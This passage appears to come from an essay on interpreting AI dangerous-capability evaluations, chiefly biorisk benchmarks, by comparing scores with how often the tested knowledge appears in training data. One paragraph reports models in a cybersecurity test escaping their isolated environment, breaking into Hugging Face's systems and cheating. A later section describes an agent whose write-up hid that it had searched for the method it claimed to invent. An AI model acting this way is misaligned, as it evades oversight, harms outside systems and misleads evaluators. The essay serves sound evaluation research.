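If a skill appears often in pretraining data and a model passes the original questions but fails when the details change, the danger is narrower but still present. The model can still help with whatever its training documents cover.

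A low score despite high exposure is less reassuring than it seems, because the model may well contain the knowledge. When Zhang and colleagues tested models alone on Long-Form Virology, they scored every refusal as zero, so a model that could answer but refused would have scored the same as one that couldn't answer. Yet 89.6% of the novices reported little difficulty in getting the information they needed despite the models' safeguards. Models working alone often beat novices who used models, so the novices weren't getting the best available help. A test of novices can therefore understate what a more skilled user would get.

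A model that scores high on a skill that rarely appears in its training data may have generalised, or it may have had help that a corpus search can't detect. CSIS describes a case that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. Models taking an internal cybersecurity test escaped from their isolated environment, broke into Hugging Face's systems, and obtained information that helped them cheat. Even a complete search of the training data would have missed this exposure, because it happened during the test.

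Checks for memorisation can also produce false positives. *Can frontier models autocomplete safety research* probed whether models had memorised certain papers, using their authors' surnames. A reader pointed out that some of the apparent hits were common surnames such as Li and Wang, which a model might guess. The researchers agreed that the probe was poor. Running the same probe on papers that appeared after a model's training ended would show how often guessing succeeds.

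When exposure and score are both low, the cause may be something other than ignorance, though ignorance is the obvious explanation. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) contains 20 tasks built from unpublished records of drug discovery and genomics laboratories. Each agent read the records available at a certain point and had to choose the next step. The researchers marked its plan against 20 to 22 criteria based on what the laboratory had decided. The best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria.

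The agents interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. One-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge. The same model could therefore help an expert, who may be able to supply the missing hint, much more than a novice, who probably can't.

If a hint doesn't help, the next thing to try is a relevant document, which was enough for O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models.

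### A worked example with exposure bins

An overall score mixes questions with very different exposure. In this made-up example, two models that trained on the same corpus take a test like WMDP, with 1,000 four-option questions. A researcher sorts the questions into bins by the number of relevant documents in the corpus and then corrects each score for guessing. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, its score is:

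score = k + (1 − k) × 25%

Rearranging gives the share it knows:

k = (score − 25%) ÷ 75%

| Relevant documents | Questions | Model A's score | Share A knows | Model B's score | Share B knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 31% | 8% | 70% | 60% |
| 1–9 | 150 | 46% | 28% | 72% | 63% |
| 10–99 | 300 | 73% | 64% | 74% | 65% |
| 100 or more | 450 | 94% | 92% | 76% | 68% |
| All | 1,000 | 74.2% | 66% | 74.2% | 66% |

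The two models have the same overall score but are not equally dangerous. Model A answers almost all the questions on widely documented material correctly but does poorly on the rest. Model B scores lower on the widely documented material, but its score drops only slightly on questions whose answers the search couldn't find in the corpus. On the 250 questions with fewer than ten relevant documents, A scores 40% and B scores 71%. B is more likely to cope with an unfamiliar problem, and it could also give more uplift, since a person searching the web would have trouble finding those answers.

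The overall score also depends on the mix of questions. If each bin had 250 questions, A would score 61% and B 73%. A test author who favours well-known facts will therefore unintentionally make A look better.

Results from small bins call for caution because the estimates are imprecise. With only 100 unexposed questions, the 95% range for A's score on them runs from about 22% to 40%, which is consistent with knowledge of none of the answers or of as many as a fifth. The count could also be wrong, since the search may have missed the relevant documents for all eight questions behind A's 8%.

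The correction assumes that a model without the knowledge scores 25%, which is too low if the test has answer shortcuts. If choosing the longest answer scored 46% in the unexposed bin, as it does on WMDP's biology questions, A's 31% would not be evidence of knowledge, and B's 70% would imply that B knew (70 − 46) ÷ (100 − 46) = 44% of the answers. The researcher should therefore measure each model's score in each bin when it sees only the answer options.

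Questions about rare facts might also be harder for reasons unrelated to exposure. To check, evaluators can give the same questions to a similar model whose corpus contains the facts. If that model does well, difficulty probably doesn't explain the first model's poor results.

### Equalising practice before comparing models

Bins account for exposure to the facts, but models also differ in how much they have practised the kind of task in a test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call such practice "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. For example, a developer might add multiple-choice questions to the pretraining data, or choose a data mix because it raises benchmark scores. Neither requires copying the test, and the researchers don't treat such training as cheating.

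One study compared models trained before November 2023 with models trained after it, 56 in all, controlling for pretraining compute. The newer models scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K. Their lead disappeared after the researchers fine-tuned every model on the same practice data (about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K).

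They also tried to create such a lead artificially by fine-tuning copies of the older models on the practice data. They compared these copies with the originals, then gave both groups the same further practice.

| Comparison | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Lead of newer models over older ones | 7.3 points | 19.1 points |
| The same lead after equal practice | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |
| Lead of older models with practice over those without | 8.6 points | 22.3 points |
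| The same lead after equal further practice | 0.6 points | 0.6 points |

Memorised test questions seem unlikely to explain the newer models' lead on MMLU. On two other benchmarks, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, newer models had no significant lead in the cloze format, which hides the other options. On the same questions in multiple-choice format, they led by about as much as on MMLU. If they had memorised the answers, they should have led in both formats.

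Exposure matters when developers compare a new model with one they already consider safe. If the new model scores 8 points higher on WMDP, it may know more hazardous biology, or it may just be better at multiple-choice tests. Giving both models the same practice on such tests helps separate these possibilities. O'Brien and colleagues did something similar with their filtered and unfiltered models, and the gap of about 10 points remained, which is good evidence that the models differed in knowledge.

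The practice data must not teach what the test is meant to measure. Multiple-choice questions on other subjects mostly teach the format, but hundreds of thousands of mathematics problems also teach mathematics, so the GSM8K result may partly reflect older models acquiring the skill. For WMDP, evaluators should train both models on harmless practice questions, because hazardous ones could teach both models the knowledge being tested and hide a real difference between them.

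Giving models equal practice helps evaluators compare them. To judge what a model can do for its users now, evaluators also need its score without that extra training. The score after practice is closer to what a determined attacker could get from an open-weight model, since anyone can fine-tune one.

### What AI proofs show about zero exposure

A solution to an open mathematical problem can't be in the training data unless someone has already found it. In 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro solved several problems posed by Paul Erdős. A model may therefore be able to produce an answer that never appeared in its training data.

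These proofs are better evidence of generalisation than a multiple-choice score. A model is very unlikely to guess a long proof, and a correct proof is correct wherever its ideas came from. The main check on exposure is whether an overlooked paper already contains the solution.

A model can learn the skills needed to solve a problem without ever seeing that problem solved, because mathematicians have published a huge number of proofs that use similar methods. *An Evolutionary Epistemology of Post-Training* describes a dispute over whether a model's solutions to such problems are new knowledge. Sceptics attribute a model's outputs to recombined elements of its training data. The paper argues that training with verified rewards, in which a model makes many attempts and a checker rewards the correct ones, works by variation and selection, much like evolution.

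For a dangerous capability, the result matters more than which side is right. If recombining known elements is enough to solve an open problem, it might also be enough to devise a hazardous procedure from steps that are individually common and harmless. If the model learned through trial and error, some of its exposure came from its own attempts during post-training, which a search of the pretraining corpus would not find.

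A model that makes discoveries in mathematics won't necessarily make them in biology. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) suggests several reasons why models' contributions might vary between fields. Developers may spend more on training for some fields, and some kinds of problem may suit models better or cost less to train on. Discoveries may also seem rarer in fields where people keep them secret or count them poorly. People are especially likely to keep hazardous discoveries secret, so a lack of public examples is weak evidence that models can't make them.

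### A training method the models hadn't seen

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, report a test in which models with zero exposure failed. Epoch AI, a research group, asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a way of improving language models after pretraining. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours for experiments and no internet access. Epoch AI compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human-invented method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper.

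Two newer models came out while the researchers were finishing the study. Both were probably trained on the paper, and they appeared to have memorized its details. In a separate experiment, the researchers gave Fable 5 the paper's text.

| Model | Exposure to the SDPO paper | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | 15% of SDPO's gain after adjusting for training time, or 35% on a generous reading |
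| Claude Fable 5 | None | No real improvement |
| GPT-6 Astra | Probably in its training data | The highest score, but below SDPO's |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Probably in its training data | Tried SDPO, gave up on it, and scored below it |
| Claude Fable 5 | Paper in the prompt | Still below SDPO |

Astra's write-up didn't mention the SDPO method, but while working, Astra searched for that name in the code it had been given. Owen and Bye conclude that memorisation explains most of Astra's score. Someone who read only the write-up might have credited Astra with inventing the method, so evaluators should read a model's working as well as its final answer.

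The newer models' better results don't prove that exposure was the cause, because those models may also be more capable in general. Testing Fable 5 with and without the paper is a cleaner comparison, since the model stays the same. Fable 5 still fell short with the paper, which suggests that the models struggled to carry out the idea as well as to come up with it.

The test covers one invention, so it can't show how often models need exposure. It may differ from the mathematical examples partly because a proof is either valid or not, while training experiments give slow, noisy results that make it harder for a model to check its work. Both older models reran near-identical experiments and reported scores inflated by chance variation. Laboratory biology also gives slow and noisy results, so it may be closer to this test than to mathematics.

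### Epoch AI's critique of biorisk evaluations

In June 2025, Anson Ho and Arden Berg reviewed the biological risk evaluations of eight AI companies for Epoch AI. The most common published benchmarks were WMDP, parts of LAB-Bench (a set of questions on biology research tasks) and the Virology Capabilities Test, or VCT. Models already scored close to the maximum on the first two. Ho and Berg considered low scores on such tests more informative than high ones, as did WMDP's developers.

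They judged VCT much more informative than WMDP. WMDP tests general hazardous knowledge in a textbook-like way, while VCT tests practical problem-solving in a virology laboratory. VCT's questions were meant to have answers that nobody could find online. Expert virologists with internet access averaged only 22.1% on questions in their own specialities.

Exposure helps explain why the two tests differ. A model trained on a large published literature should score well on WMDP. If the answers to VCT's questions are as rare in pretraining data as intended, a high score on VCT belongs in the low-exposure, high-score group, where generalisation is one of the main explanations. A developer could check how rare the answers are by searching its corpus for documents that state the facts behind each question.

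The published descriptions of many other evaluations give too little detail to interpret the results. In a trial of Claude Opus 4, for example, Anthropic set a threshold of five times the score of people using only the internet. Those people scored 25%, which would put the threshold at 125%, and the published description didn't explain whether a score could exceed 100%. Some secrecy is necessary to protect hazardous details, but Anthropic could have stated the range of possible scores without revealing any.

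The critique's final point was that the companies' evaluations left out physical obstacles. Making a biological weapon takes manual skill and expensive laboratory equipment that is hard to obtain unnoticed. Counting how often a skill appears in the pretraining data can't settle this objection. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) had also described the research as immature, often speculative and limited in its methods.

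Epoch AI also replied to the sceptics that expert virologists don't seem to rank manual skill far above other obstacles, that some tacit knowledge isn't manual, and that many people already have access to laboratories. Ho and Berg concluded that the evaluations didn't provide strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but that nobody could rule it out. They therefore largely supported Anthropic's decision to add stronger protections for Claude Opus 4.

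### Laboratory evidence since the critique

SecureBio, the organisation behind VCT, has tested some AI-generated protocols in real laboratories. According to *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, these tests confirmed that the models' abilities carry over to real applications. The result partly answers the complaint that evaluations consist only of text, but a working protocol doesn't show that a novice could follow it.

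The trial with novices that Marshall and colleagues describe does address this. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, who spent eight weeks attempting tasks that model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. Half could use LLMs and the internet, and the other half could use only the internet. The LLMs had no safety classifiers, so classifiers can't explain the result.

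Of the participants with access to models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without, a difference that isn't statistically significant. Those with models were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. In a later analysis that pooled the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62, which makes a very large effect unlikely.

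Written tests showed a larger effect. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus. If a fifth of those using only the internet had succeeded, about 54% of those with a model would have. The contrast with the laboratory trial supports the sceptics' view that writing a plan is much easier than carrying it out.

But manual skill wasn't the only obstacle. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reanalysed one of the tasks. Its first step, choosing which DNA fragments to join, required only a computer. The original analysis recorded 56 participants in the model group as having requested the right materials. Only 12 of them (21%) finished the task, which suggested that most had failed at the laboratory work.

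The laboratory notebooks, however, showed that many participants had requested the right fragments along with wrong ones, then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used both the right fragments and the right method, so the success rate in the laboratory work may have been as high as 12 out of 29, or 41%. The models had often given incorrect advice, and according to Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes.

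No training document would normally state which of a particular set of fragments to join, so all the models had equally low exposure to the answer. The newer models seem to be better at the procedure. A trial that finds no uplift can therefore go out of date even if no new hazardous text enters the training data.

### What exposure evidence can add to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In one type, the developer argues that the model cannot help anyone cause a certain harm. To make this argument for a hazardous subject, the developer has to consider several ways a user might still get help.

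| How the model might help | What exposure evidence adds | What other evidence the case needs |
|---|---|---|
| It recalls the material | A low count in every stage of training, with an estimate of what the search missed, makes this less likely | Closed-book tests with strong elicitation and no refusals |
| It works out the answer | Counts for the procedure may help, but a zero count for the answer doesn't rule this out | New tasks whose answers nobody has published |
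| It interprets documents that the user supplies | Almost nothing | Open-book tests |
| The user fine-tunes it on the missing material | An idea of how much the model would have to learn | An attempt to restore the ability by fine-tuning |

Exposure evidence can more easily weaken a claim that a model lacks a capability than establish one. If a model scores near chance but its corpus contains thousands of documents that state the answers, the developer should explain why the model didn't learn them. Without a good explanation, poor elicitation or refusal is a serious possibility. If the corpus contains almost none of those documents, the low score is easier to believe, but the developer still needs evidence for the other rows of the table.

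Evaluators can also use exposure to choose their questions, since performance on common facts is weak evidence of how a model handles rare ones. A developer could sample questions from each exposure bin and publish the results for each bin separately, to show whether a new model has improved only on well-documented material or also on questions with little or no exposure.

A developer might instead accept that its model knows the material and argue that it gives no uplift, because all the information is public. A high count in public text supports the claim that the information is available, but in Zhang and colleagues' study, novices with models did much better than novices who had the whole internet but no models. To support the claim that its model gives no uplift, the developer would need to compare people using the model with people using a search engine. Giving some participants in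 both groups the relevant documents would also show whether the model only saves them the search or helps them understand the material.
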